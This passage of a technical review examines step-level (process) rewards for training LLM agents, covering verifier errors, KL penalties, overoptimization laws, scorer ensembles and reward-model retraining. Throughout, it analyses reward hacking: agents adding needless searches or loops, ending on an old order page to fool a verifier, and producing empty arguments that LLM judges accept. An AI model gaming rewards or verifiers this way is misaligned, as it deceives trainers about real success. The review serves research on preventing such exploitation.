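Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-Supervised Non-Verifiable Agentic Tasks*, keep some information from failures in every group. Their rule, ReNorm, shifts the step scores instead of multiplying them. Each step before the final answer gets

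step reward = process + outcome − 1

The process score lies between 0 and 1, and the outcome is either 0 or 1. In a successful rollout, each step's reward is its score. In a failed one, a step that scored 0.9 gets −0.1 and a step that scored 0.1 gets −0.9. No step in a failed rollout gets a positive reward, but a sensible search can still be penalized less than a useless one.

As with other summed step scores, the agent can increase its reward by adding needless searches to a successful rollout. In a failed one, each further step usually lowers the reward, so an agent that expects to fail does better by answering at once. In the training run that Xu and colleagues examined, needless searches did not become a problem because the agent settled on one search per question, which suited the questions. Tasks that take fifty steps would be a harder test of whether the agent avoids needless searches.

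An agent trained with ReNorm averaged 49.1% on three sets of questions. Adding all the step scores to the outcome gave 44.6%, and using the unadjusted step scores gave 38.4%. Xu and colleagues did not test multiplication, so the comparison doesn't show whether shifting is better than a strict gate.

ReNorm depends heavily on the scorer too. Xu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to score searches, and it judged 61.3% of steps correctly on their own test, compared with 59.0% for the same model without this training. Despite this small gap, a 3-billion-parameter agent averaged 37.5% across seven sets of questions with the trained scorer, 32.9% with the untrained one and 32.7% with a standard method that uses only outcomes. They attribute part of the difference in the agent's results to the fact that the untrained model often failed to produce a valid score in the required format.

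### Successes that deserve less credit

Counting step rewards only after verified success still reinforces some bad steps, even if the verifier is perfect. If the agent opens three irrelevant pages before it finds and orders the right pillows, the rollout succeeds, and GRPO gives the detour the same positive advantage as the order. Multiplying the reward by a quality score reduces the detour's credit if the scorer gives the detour a low score. Adding a small quality bonus barely changes that credit.

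Search agents can also succeed by calling a tool, ignoring the results and answering from memory. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) rewards an agent for showing that it used the results. After each search, the agent must state whether the results helped and, if so, cite the numbered passages. A program checks that the passages exist and that the citations match the statement.

The trainer then picks one step with valid citations and changes the evidence. If the agent called the results helpful, the trainer replaces the cited passages with unrelated text and measures how far the agent's probability of answering "yes" falls. If the agent called them unhelpful, the trainer inserts a passage that looks relevant, which should raise the probability. The further the probability moves in the expected direction, the larger the reward.

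This is harder to fake than a citation, because the agent has to respond differently to different evidence. But it tests only how the agent judges the passages, so an agent could learn to recognise irrelevant text and still answer from memory. Ma and colleagues partly address this with a judge that checks whether the cited passages support the final answer.

The reward averages three terms, for citations, sensitivity to evidence and the answer, without requiring the answer to be correct. During training, the answer term gradually shifts from measuring whether the evidence supports the answer to measuring whether the answer is correct. Late in training, a wrong answer with perfect citations and a sensitivity score of 0.6 earns about (1 + 0.6 + 0) / 3 = 0.53, while a correct answer from memory, with no search, earns at most 0.33. This ranking encourages the agent to use its tools, but it also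 rewards failed rollouts for good citations. Multiplying the two evidence terms by the outcome would prevent this, but those terms would then give the agent no signal when every rollout fails.

The method did well in its current form. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts, a language-model judge accepted 67.2% of the agent's answers. An agent with the same tools, trained on answers and format, reached 61.7%. Ma and colleagues first fine-tuned their agent on examples from GPT-5, but with fine-tuning alone it reached only 45.5%.

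### What verifier errors do to a gate

All these rules assume that the verifier is right. Suppose an agent completes 10% of its tasks, and the verifier accepts 90% of the successes and 10% of the failures. Out of 100 rollouts, it accepts 9 of the 10 successes and 9 of the 90 failures. Half of the rollouts that receive gated rewards are therefore failures, even though 90% of the verifier's verdicts are correct.

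| True success rate | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Failures among accepted rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 10% | 100% | 10% | 47% |
| 10% | 90% | 1% | 9% |
| 50% | 90% | 10% | 10% |

The gate becomes much more reliable if the verifier accepts fewer failures or the agent improves, but barely more reliable if the verifier accepts every real success. It is therefore least reliable early in training and on hard tasks, which is where trainers most want step rewards.

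A wrong verdict does more damage when the outcome reward is multiplied by step scores. In the group of four rollouts above, suppose the verifier wrongly accepts C, which browsed without buying. With outcome rewards alone, A, B and C would each get an advantage of +0.58. With multiplication, C gets +1.60, B gets 0, and A, which bought the right pillows, gets −0.53. Capping the process score at 1, as *HaPRL* does, reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it.

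The agent can also learn which failures the verifier accepts. At the error rates above, an honest attempt has an 18% chance of acceptance, from 9% real successes and 9% accepted failures. Suppose the agent can end a rollout on the page for an old pillow order, and the verifier wrongly accepts this as a new purchase 30% of the time. Training will then favour this trick because it is accepted more often than an honest attempt. The verifier's error rate on current rollouts therefore doesn't predict its error rate after further training.

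For web agents, the verifier is often a language model that reads the rollout and looks at screenshots. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) tested 12 such judges on 1,302 rollouts labelled by experts. None of the judges reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the rollouts each one accepted were failures. The tasks' own rule-based checkers were more precise, at about 84%, but accepted only about 56% of the real successes. Missing a success wastes a useful example and can give a correct rollout a negative advantage, but it doesn't reward the agent for failing.

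Later judges did better. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) introduced WebJudge, which first identifies a task's key requirements and the most relevant screenshots, and agreed with people about 85% of the time. Agreement alone is a poor guide for training, since the verifier in the example above is right 90% of the time and still rewards as many failures as successes. The share of failures that a judge accepts as successes is more useful. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that this share was at least 22% for WebJudge and close to zero for the paper's own verifier, which scores detailed criteria and separates the agent's conduct from the result.

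If an agent succeeds 10% of the time and the verifier accepts 90% of successes and 22% of failures, about 69% of the rollouts that receive step rewards would be failures. If the verifier accepted only 1% of failures, that share would be 9%. A trainer who wants step rewards to depend on the verifier should therefore have people check a sample of accepted rollouts from the current policy, and repeat the check as the policy changes. If the trainer controls the website, a program that reads the order from the database is safer than a judge that reads the page, because the agent can't pass by making an old order look like a new one.

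## How hard should an agent be allowed to optimise a fixed step reward?

Shaping, milestone credit and gating change which steps earn a reward. A trainer can also leave the step reward as it is and limit how far training optimises the policy for it. Four common ways to do this are a KL penalty, an ensemble of scorers, a process-reward weight that falls during training, and early stopping. Most are based on the idea that a fixed scorer is roughly accurate on familiar behaviour and becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from it.

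### What a KL penalty does to a loop

KL divergence measures how far the trained policy, π, has moved from a reference policy, π_ref. To estimate it, the trainer samples rollouts from π and averages the logarithm of π's probability for each rollout divided by π_ref's probability for it. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The trainer then maximises

average reward under π − c · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

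where c is the price of each nat. (Papers often write β for c, but β means something else in the law below.)

The best policy for this objective has an exact form, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use for single answers. For whole rollouts, it holds if the website always responds to an action in the same way:

π(rollout) ∝ π_ref(rollout) · exp(reward / c)

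Suppose each basket loop earns b, and the reference policy goes round the loop with probability q. One more loop then multiplies the rollout's weight by q · exp(b/c). If that number is above 1, extra loops always help, and the agent keeps looping until its turns run out. The penalty prevents this only if

c > b / ln(1/q)

With q = 5%, the penalty coefficient must be above 0.10 to discourage a loop that earns 0.3. If the trainer adds up every page's score, the loop earns 1.3 and the coefficient must be above 0.43.

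The penalty per nat is the same for honest improvement as for exploiting the loop. Take a task that the reference policy completes 1% of the time, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The best policy succeeds more than 99% of the time if c = 0.10, but only about 9% of the time if c = 0.43. So if a trainer adds up every score, a penalty large enough to stop the loop also stops most of the learning. If the trainer uses signed changes in score instead, b is 0 and no penalty is needed to stop the loop.

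Opryshko and colleagues describe the same tension and try to do without the reference policy. When a new experience brings an unexpected reward, their method simulates further training with and without it, and keeps the experience only if the agent's current estimate of return doesn't fall. The method worked in small grid worlds and on simulated robots, but it needs a starting set of experiences free of exploitation, and the simulated training would take a lot of compute for a language model.

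Many recent recipes drop the KL penalty. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) trained GRPO on mathematics and found an average accuracy of 53.4% with the penalty and 54.0% without it. *Reducing Cognitive Overhead in Tool Use via Multi-Small-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) dropped it when training a tool-using mathematics system, citing earlier work in which the model adapted more freely to its reward signals without it. That freedom is useful when a program checks the answer, but it becomes dangerous when a fallible model scores the steps. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) note in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers have abandoned the penalty for rule-based rewards, and warn that doing so with reward models or LLM judges risks exploitation.

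### Where the true reward peaks

The best-known measurement of how far is too far comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller scorers, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then trained a policy against each small scorer, without a KL penalty, and tracked the true score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the true score followed

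R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly the scorer's errors eat into it. The slope of this curve is

dR/dd = α − β log d − β

The slope is zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the true score peaks at

d = exp(α/β − 1)

This point is a maximum because the second derivative, −β/d, is negative. The gain at the peak is β times d. It falls back to zero at d = exp(α/β), which is e (about 2.7) times as far from the start as the peak.

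The exponential makes the peak very sensitive to the scorer's quality. If α = 1 and β = 0.4, the true score peaks at a divergence of 20 nats. Reducing β to 0.3 moves the peak to 106 nats. Gao and colleagues found that larger scorers had a smaller β, while α barely changed. Policy size mattered much less, and policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence.

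Divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of updates, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of updates. If an agent's success followed the same pattern and peaked at update 200, it would fall back to its starting level by about update 540.

A KL penalty didn't raise the peak true score in these experiments. At any given divergence, the true score was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

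The law is a curve fitted to data, and it fails near the start, where it implies an infinite slope. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that it also fits methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's preferences treated as the truth. Choudhury trained his household agent with an online relative of these methods, and its success also rose and then fell. Both sets of fits used single responses, so someone training an agent can rely on the curve's shape more safely than on its numbers.

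The 2022 experiments gave no clean rule for how the peak depends on the scorer's training data. Aouad and colleagues supply one. If K is the KL budget and M is the number of comparisons in the scorer's training data, they prove that the gain in true reward can't exceed

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true rewards and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a new prompt. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), a larger budget can't raise this ceiling, and the policy increasingly optimises the scorer's errors. Ten times as much data therefore justifies only about 2.3 more nats.

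Their experiments varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The square root of log M fitted the best true reward closely (R² = 0.992), plain log M almost as well (0.990), and the square root of M much less well (0.803). They reweighted or chose among sampled answers and did not train a policy, so the 2.3 nats may not apply to reinforcement learning, which uses far more divergence for the same gain. Still, a trainer shouldn't expect more step labels of the same kind to make a long run safe.

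### Which policy to stay close to

The reference policy in a KL penalty can be the one from before any reinforcement learning or a more recent one. Choudhury trains in rounds and uses the policy from the previous round, because he trained the current PRM on that policy's rollouts. Moving far from it would take the agent into states outside the PRM's training data.

The reference policy for a trained scorer should therefore be the policy whose behaviour the scorer learned from. The trainer should update the reference whenever they retrain the scorer, and otherwise keep it fixed.

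Many trainers move the reference for another reason, which is to keep training from stalling. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), which trains reasoning models for unusually long runs, found that the KL term gradually dominated the loss and shrank the policy's updates. It therefore periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy, but this also removes the limit on total drift. KL behaves roughly like a squared distance, so three stages of 5 nats each in the same direction put the policy about 45 nats from its starting point, not 15.

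Ackermann and colleagues nevertheless got better results in a summarisation task by resetting the reference. They argue that resets lead training towards flat regions, where small changes to the policy barely change the reward. Exploits, such as an odd piece of formatting that makes a judge accept a wrong answer, often sit on sharp peaks. The argument doesn't cover a scorer that is wrong across a whole flat region, as a judge that approves of every extra search could be.

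An LLM judge isn't trained on the agent's rollouts, so the rule gives no natural reference policy. In that case, staying near the initial policy only keeps the agent close to behaviour that people have had a chance to inspect.

### How small changes add up over a long rollout

Suppose the reference policy makes a needless detour on 1% of its steps and the trained policy on 5%. The KL divergence is only 0.04 nats per step, so the change looks negligible if the trainer monitors the average divergence per step or per token. Over 50 steps, however, the divergence adds up to 2.1 nats, the expected number of detours rises from 0.5 to 2.5, and the share of rollouts with no detour falls from 61% to 8%.

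Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, measured this accumulation on command-line tasks. They calculated the negative logarithm of each action's probability under the base model, which is higher for less likely actions. The average was 12.20 for the trained agent's actions and 10.25 for the base model's, and the two distributions overlapped heavily. But when they summed the log ratio between the trained and base policies over whole successful rollouts, the total was about 228 for the trained agent and 26 for the base model.

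The two measurements aren't quite comparable, because the second includes the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. Averaged over the trained agent's own rollouts, that log ratio is the KL divergence. The 228 nats covers only successes, so it is a rough estimate of how far the agent had moved. Reinforcement learning generally improved these agents when they had enough turns, so a large total is not in itself a sign of exploitation. But a limit of 20 nats, which was sensible for single answers in the example above, would have ruled this agent out.

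Divergence in action probabilities also doesn't measure where the actions lead. A slightly higher chance of clicking "back" may be harmless on one page and prevent the order on another. *Correlated Proxies* instead penalises changes in how often the policy visits each state. In its test environments, training without a penalty always led to exploitation, and penalising changes in state visits prevented it in practice as well as in theory. This penalty is harder to implement because the trainer has to compare two distributions of visited states, which a language model doesn't output. A shop's trainer could at least record the shares of rollouts that reach the basket and the order page, and watch for the first rising while the second falls.

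### Using several scorers

An ensemble scores each step with several models and combines the results. Averaging reduces the influence of any one model. Taking the minimum gives a step a high reward only if every model scores it highly. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean penalises disagreement, on the assumption that scores vary most for unfamiliar behaviour. The table applies these rules, and the median, to invented scores from five models.

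| Step | Five scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good and familiar | 0.7, 0.6, 0.7, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Good but unusual | 0.9, 0.3, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.31 |
| Useless, one scorer wrong | 0.9, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Useless, all scorers wrong | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.81 |

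Every rule handles a single mistaken scorer. The two most cautious rules also give a low reward to a good step that is hard to score, which discourages the agent from trying new approaches. No rule helps when all five scorers make the same mistake, because there is no disagreement to penalise and even the minimum score is high.

Averaging has the same limit in algebraic form. If each scorer's error is the sum of a shared part and an independent part, the error of the average over n scorers has variance

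shared variance + independent variance / n

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that when a learned reward is close to the true one, a policy trained on it keeps most of its gain, and uses this to work out how quickly averaging over separate training runs helps. Averaging five scorers cuts the variance of their independent errors to a fifth, but it doesn't reduce the errors they share, and separate runs on the same data can all learn the same mistake.

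Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested where useful differences between reward models come from. They trained five language models from scratch that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but disagreed much more once a policy had trained against one of them. Those built from the same pretrained model shared more errors. Ensembles drawn from different pretrained models therefore worked better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning, and both beat single reward models. Taking the minimum of an ensemble's scores did worse than the other ways of combining them.

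None of these ensembles eliminated exploitation, because all their scorers rewarded some of the same flaws. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants gave formulaic answers.

Choudhury tested whether an ensemble could detect an agent's exploitation without measuring its success. He trained several PRMs on different parts of his rollout data, and their scores all kept rising while the agent's success fell. The PRMs probably made similar errors because all their training examples came from one policy on one set of tasks. He doesn't report how far the scores spread, so disagreement may have grown even as every score increased. The average and minimum scores would still have risen.

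Using models from different developers doesn't guarantee independent errors either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. The reward was the probability that an LLM judge would answer "Yes" to "Is the answer correct?" Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, then collapsed in longer training while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to repeat its answer and call it the only logical conclusion.

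A follow-up experiment used four judges: the model itself and models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward was the average of their log-probabilities, which is stricter than an average of probabilities. If three judges give 0.9 and one gives 0.01, the average log-probability corresponds to a probability of 0.29, while the ordinary average is 0.68. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the policy learned to produce empty arguments that most of the judges accepted.

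Rentschler and Roberts found that giving the judge the correct answers to a small share of the training problems preserved accuracy better than adding three more judges. Accuracy stayed stable when the judge had answers to 10% of the problems and declined only slightly with 1%. An agent trainer could similarly give the judge the database record of the order in a small share of rollouts, though they did not test agents or step scores.

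The computation required is a further obstacle. Five scorers make 250 judgments for each 50-step rollout. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs that need less computation, such as several small output layers on one shared model, or a single model made by averaging the weights of several. Sharing a model makes the scorers more alike, but Eisenstein and colleagues found it useful for scorers to differ.

### Fading out the process reward

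A trainer can also use step scores while the agent is learning the basics and remove them before it learns to exploit them. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, tested this on agents that edit film trailers. They built 797 tasks from 49 films and their released trailers, using 716 for training and 81, from six other films, for testing. There were four types of task:

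- choosing the shots for part of a trailer
- putting shots in order
- trimming each shot to length
- finishing the sound and transitions.

The agent, Qwen3.5-9B, could inspect frames, analyse audio and run editing commands for up to 100 turns. Each run had 50 updates, with 16 tasks per update and eight rollouts per task. An LLM judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each turn +1, 0 or −1. Three judgments were averaged, which reduces random error but not any consistent bias. A different model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, supplied the parts of the outcome score that a program couldn't calculate.

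The advantage of each turn was

A = A_outcome + λ · A_process

with the process scores normalised separately at each turn number. One run kept λ at 0.5 throughout. Another used 0.5 up to update 20, then reduced it to zero by update 30:

λ = 0.5 · (1 − (u − 20)/10)³, where u is the update number

This curve falls quickly at first. By update 25, λ is only 0.06. The remaining 20 updates used outcome rewards alone.

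The next table gives the average scores on the test tasks and the number of turns the outcome-only agent took. The fixed-weight score for ordering shots is calculated from the overall score and the other three.

| Task | Turns | Untrained | Outcome only | Fixed λ | Faded λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing shots | 34.8 | 0.657 | 0.821 | 0.482 | 0.804 |
| Ordering shots | 32.3 | 0.303 | 0.500 | about 0.46 | 0.552 |
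| Trimming shots | 37.7 | 0.205 | 0.356 | 0.276 | 0.348 |
| Sound and transitions | 65.4 | 0.152 | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.293 |
| All tasks | 45.1 | 0.284 | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |

With a fixed weight, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell after update 30. The agent continued to gather evidence and often failed to deliver a result.

| Behaviour on the test tasks | Outcome only | Fixed λ | Faded λ |
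|---|---|---|---|
| Runs cut off by the budget | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |
| Turns per run | 45.1 | 82.4 | 56.9 |
| Tool calls per run | 52.2 | 165.8 | 99.5 |

The judge's instructions suggest how this could happen. A turn that found new, relevant information earned +1, while routine file operations earned 0. Suppose that at turn 30 one of eight rollouts writes its finished answer to a file and scores 0, while the other seven inspect new frames and score +1. After normalisation, the turn that finishes the task has a process advantage of −2.5, or about −1.2 once multiplied by λ. Unless that rollout's outcome advantage is larger than 1.2, the update makes finishing less likely. Each decision between looking again and finishing favours looking again, even without adding up rewards over many turns.

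Step rewards helped most on the longest tasks, sound and transitions. Agents trained with the faded weight scored 45.4% higher there than agents trained on outcome rewards alone, and even the fixed weight did better than outcome rewards. On the three shorter types, the faded weight raised scores by at most 10.4% and lowered them slightly on two. Zhao and colleagues suggest that credit for whole rollouts is less useful when good and bad turns are mixed together. They had the judge label the untrained agent's turns and calculated a mixing score, which is 0 if the non-neutral turns are all good or all bad and 1 if they are evenly split. It was 0.65 for sound and transitions and between 0.30 and 0.39 for the other types.

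The damage from the fixed weight is the firmest result. A program scores the choice of shots against the real trailer, so the fall from 0.821 to 0.482 doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. The untrained agent scored 0.657, and selecting every shot would have scored 0.478. The benefit of fading is less certain because it comes mostly from sound and transitions, where an LLM judge from the same Gemini family as the step scorer supplied the whole outcome score.

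Zhao and colleagues also saw the fixed-weight run go wrong, around update 30, before they chose when to fade the weight. Someone training an agent on a new task wouldn't know this in advance. The faded run started from the fixed-weight run's checkpoint at update 20, and each method had only one training seed. They report no run with a smaller constant weight, so it isn't clear whether the schedule matters or whether 0.5 was too high for 50 updates.

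Fading out the process reward didn't remove all of its effects. After 20 updates on outcomes alone, the agent still made almost twice as many tool calls as the outcome-only agent and ran out of budget more often. Some of the extra calls may have been useful, since the agent also scored higher. DeepSeek used the opposite order for R1's preference rewards, adding them only for the last 400 updates. That also limits the agent's exposure to them, but it leaves no later stage in which outcome rewards can correct what the agent learned.

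### What to watch, and when to stop

Early stopping needs a measurement that the policy isn't being trained to raise. The process reward is unsuitable because it is highest when the policy exploits it most. The trainer should instead measure verified success on tasks held out from training at several points in the run, save a copy of the policy each time, and return to the best copy when success stops improving. Choudhury chooses among his policies this way, but says that measuring success is difficult to scale.

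One reason is that his policy updates score possible actions in stored states without playing the game to the end, so each measurement needs a fresh set of complete rollouts. Chance variation makes small falls hard to detect without many rollouts. With 134 test games, the size of one of his test sets, a fall from 82% to 70% is about 2.3 standard errors, which is just enough to notice. A fall from 82% to 79% would take about 1,400 rollouts at each checkpoint to reach two standard errors, or roughly 90,000 turns at 65 turns per rollout. By the time the fall is large enough to detect with fewer rollouts, the agent has already been exploiting the scorer for a while.

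Frequent testing would also have been a burden in the trailer-editing experiment. A full test used four attempts at each of 81 tasks, or 324 rollouts, while one training update used 128. Running the full test after every update would have more than tripled the total number of rollouts. Zhao and colleagues instead ran one attempt per task every ten updates during training and left the repeated attempts until the end.

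A trainer who already uses an outcome reward can get a warning without running extra tests, because the verifier already checks every training rollout. If the process reward rises while the outcome reward falls over several updates, the trainer can then run a proper test on held-out tasks. Turns per rollout, tool calls and the share of rollouts cut off by the budget are also easy to record. In trailer editing, the share of rollouts cut off would have been an obvious sign. None of these signs is proof on its own, since longer tasks may need more turns.

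The size of the policy's gradient may be another signal that takes little compute to measure. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics with an LLM judge and saw the gradient grow sharply as the model began to exploit the judge and true accuracy collapsed. Penalising large gradients prevented the collapse and worked better than a KL penalty across their experiments. However, they tested single answers, and an agent that slowly adds searches may never cause such a sharp increase in the gradient.

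Early stopping also leaves the scorer's mistake in place. Rentschler and Roberts point out that it avoided the collapse in their experiment, but that a longer run would encounter the same weakness again. If a task has a reliable verifier, the trainer can remove the process reward at the stopping point and continue on outcomes. Otherwise, the trainer has to accept the best checkpoint or change the scorer.

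## Does retraining the reward model on the agent's latest attempts help?

Agents in text games, computer use and web research have improved with reward models that trainers retrained on the agents' latest attempts. However, when researchers compared updated and fixed reward models on agents, updating added at most 4.5 percentage points.

### Why an accurate scorer goes out of date

Suppose the shopping agent clicks to add the pillows to the basket in 1,000 early rollouts, and 750 of them end in a correct order. The PRM learns to score that click at 0.75, and training makes the click more common. After 300 updates, the agent adds the pillows in nearly every rollout but often fails to finish the order afterwards, so only 20% of these rollouts end in a correct order. The PRM still scores the click at 0.75 because it was trained on rollouts from the earlier policy, but the correct score for the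 current policy is 0.20.

Researchers call this mismatch distribution shift. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a reward model fitted to the initial policy's outputs gives an inconsistent estimate for a later policy, meaning that more data from the initial policy would not remove the error.

A scorer can also fail on steps unlike those in its training data. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) notes that a PRM may rank familiar solutions reasonably well but fail to judge individual steps when the reasoning format changes. The survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues says that changes in subject and difficulty can also cause failures. Reinforcement learning can change the agent's format and habits within a few hundred updates.

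### The retraining loop in AgentPRM

Choudhury's method, AgentPRM, deals with this by repeating a loop:

1. Run the current policy several times on each training task.
2. Label each step with the average later reward of the rollouts that took it.
3. Train a PRM on these labels.
4. Train the policy against the new PRM, with a KL penalty that keeps it close to the policy from step 1.
5. Go back to step 1 with the new policy.

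In step 4, the policy proposes two actions in a stored state, the PRM scores both, and the update makes the higher-scoring one more likely. The method doesn't sum the scores over a rollout, so the agent can't accumulate reward by repeating a loop of actions.

Choudhury tested this on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, using one 3-billion-parameter model as the policy and another as the PRM. The last column of the table shows success when a PRM also chooses each action from 16 proposals during play.

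| Policy | Success | Actions per game | Success with 16 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 64.9% | 14.9 | 67.9% |
| After round 1 | 73.9% | 14.0 | 84.3% |
| After round 2 | 85.8% | 12.6 | 88.8% |
| After round 3 | 88.1% | 12.7 | 91.0% |

In each round, success rose and then levelled off. Choudhury attributes the levelling off to the policy exploiting the PRM beyond its training data, and the next rise to the retrained PRM. He thinks the small gain in round 3 probably reflects the limits of a 3-billion-parameter model.

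Other results in the same paper suggest that the first PRM was still useful after round 1. Using it then to choose among 16 proposed actions raised success by ten points, so its scores still distinguished better actions from worse ones. Choudhury also repeated the first round with the same PRM and starting policy but more exploration. Prompting the agent to try different strategies during training brought success to 84%, and taking half of the training states from an expert's games brought it to 82%. Better exploration with the old PRM therefore achieved almost as high a success rate as a second round with a new one. Choudhury doesn't report a run that trained against the first PRM for as long as all three rounds combined, which would show how much retraining added.

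### What 70,000 rollouts changed

In the run where success fell from 82% to 70% while the process reward kept rising, the PRM had been trained on 10,000 rollouts, and success began to fall after 400 updates. The experiment was meant to compare this PRM with one trained on 70,000 rollouts, but the published exploitation curve covers only the smaller set. We therefore don't know whether seven times as much data prevents the fall, delays it or makes no difference.

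The larger number appears in two other experiments. PRMs trained on 70,000 rollouts did about equally well whether they learned to predict the value of an action or to rank pairs of actions. The other experiment tried to steady the noisy run in which success had dropped from 64% to 32%. Choudhury changed what the PRM learned to predict:

new target = (1 − α) · Q + α · A

Here Q is the noisy estimate from 10,000 rollouts, and A is an advantage he estimated from 70,000 rollouts of a reference policy with about 65% success. With α = 0.5, the agent improved steadily for 700 updates and reached 82%. More data probably helped, but the target also changed from a value to a mixture of value and advantage.

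The number of rollouts used in the three main rounds is unclear. Choudhury reports 10,000 per round when describing the set-up, but 70,000 in a later table with the same success rates for the first two rounds.

### A judge that learns alongside a computer-use agent

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, update the scorer after every batch of rollouts. Their scorer is a language model that reasons about a step and then votes +1 or −1. It votes three times on each step, and the step's reward is

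R = outcome + average vote

where the outcome is +1 for success and −1 for failure. Each vote earns the judge R × vote, so a vote pays when it agrees with the combined verdict. Reinforcement learning then trains the judge on these rewards and the agent on R.

They tested this on ALFWorld and on OSWorld, a set of tasks in which agents operate ordinary desktop software.

| Measure | Fixed judge | Retrained judge |
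|---|---|---|
| OSWorld success, task types used in training | 48.3% | 49.6% |
| OSWorld success, other task types | 19.8% | 20.0% |
| ALFWorld success, familiar settings | 51.1% | 55.6% |
| ALFWorld success, unfamiliar settings | 59.3% | 61.8% |
| Judge's accuracy on OSWorld steps | 86.0% | 88.7% |
| Judge's accuracy on ALFWorld steps | 47.0% | 52.4% |

Both the judge and the agent improved more on ALFWorld, where the judge had started out much less accurate. On OSWorld, the larger of the two gains was about three tasks out of 230. Wang and colleagues don't plot the judge's votes against success during training, so we can't tell whether retraining reduced exploitation or simply gave the agent better guidance.

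They also had a language model make tasks easier when the agent's success rate fell below 20% and harder when it rose above 80%. This raised success to 52.1% on the familiar OSWorld tasks and 60.2% on the familiar ALFWorld tasks, both larger gains than retraining the judge had brought. Adjusting the difficulty also helps the judge, because it needs both successes and failures to learn from.

The update rule normalises the judge's rewards over the three votes on a step, so the judge learns nothing when all three agree. This makes the most reliable exploits the hardest to correct. If a trick gets past the judge 95% of the time, all three votes will be wrong in 86% of cases, and only the other 14% can correct it. If the trick works every time, the judge never learns to reject it. Comparing votes across rollouts with different outcomes could avoid this.

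### Learning from an expert's solutions

A scorer can also learn by comparing the policy's current work with an expert's. In *rePIRL*, Wu and colleagues update the scorer and then the policy on every batch of mathematics or programming problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the expert, writes four solutions to each problem in advance. Each scorer update raises the average step reward of these solutions and lowers that of the policy's attempts. If the policy finds a useless kind of step that scores well, the next update lowers its score. The policy trains on the outcome plus the step rewards, which have a weight of only 0.05 or 0.1.

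Wu and colleagues found that training the scorer against the policy was unstable. If the scorer is trained to treat every attempt by the policy as bad, it also learns to give correct work low scores. They therefore counted correct attempts as expert solutions and used only failures as bad examples. With this change, a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 33.5% on five mathematics tests, compared with 31.7% both without the change and with outcome rewards alone. The lead over outcome rewards shrank to 0.7 points when they averaged 16 attempts at each problem, which is a more reliable measure. Training took 13.3 hours instead of 9. They leave agents to future work.

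Choudhury tested a related method on agents. His InversePRM needs no outcome rewards, because its PRM learns to distinguish an expert's steps from those of every earlier policy. In ALFWorld, the agent's score rose from 64.9% to 82.8% after one round and 86.6% after two. The expert scored 91.0%.

### Criteria that change with the agent

A trainer who uses an LLM judge can update its written criteria, often called rubrics, instead of its weights. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) did this in *DR Tulu* for an agent that writes long research reports with citations. Before training, a language model searches the web for each question and writes criteria that stay in use throughout. At every training update, GPT-4.1 reads the agent's latest attempts and adds new criteria. Some of these reward useful findings, while others penalise tricks, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make the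 citations look accurate.

The criteria apply to the finished report, so they aren't a process reward, but a trainer could update criteria for steps in the same way. Without the new criteria, average performance was up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened as training went on. Shao and colleagues attribute the growing gap to new knowledge the agent found, but don't test the penalties for tricks separately.

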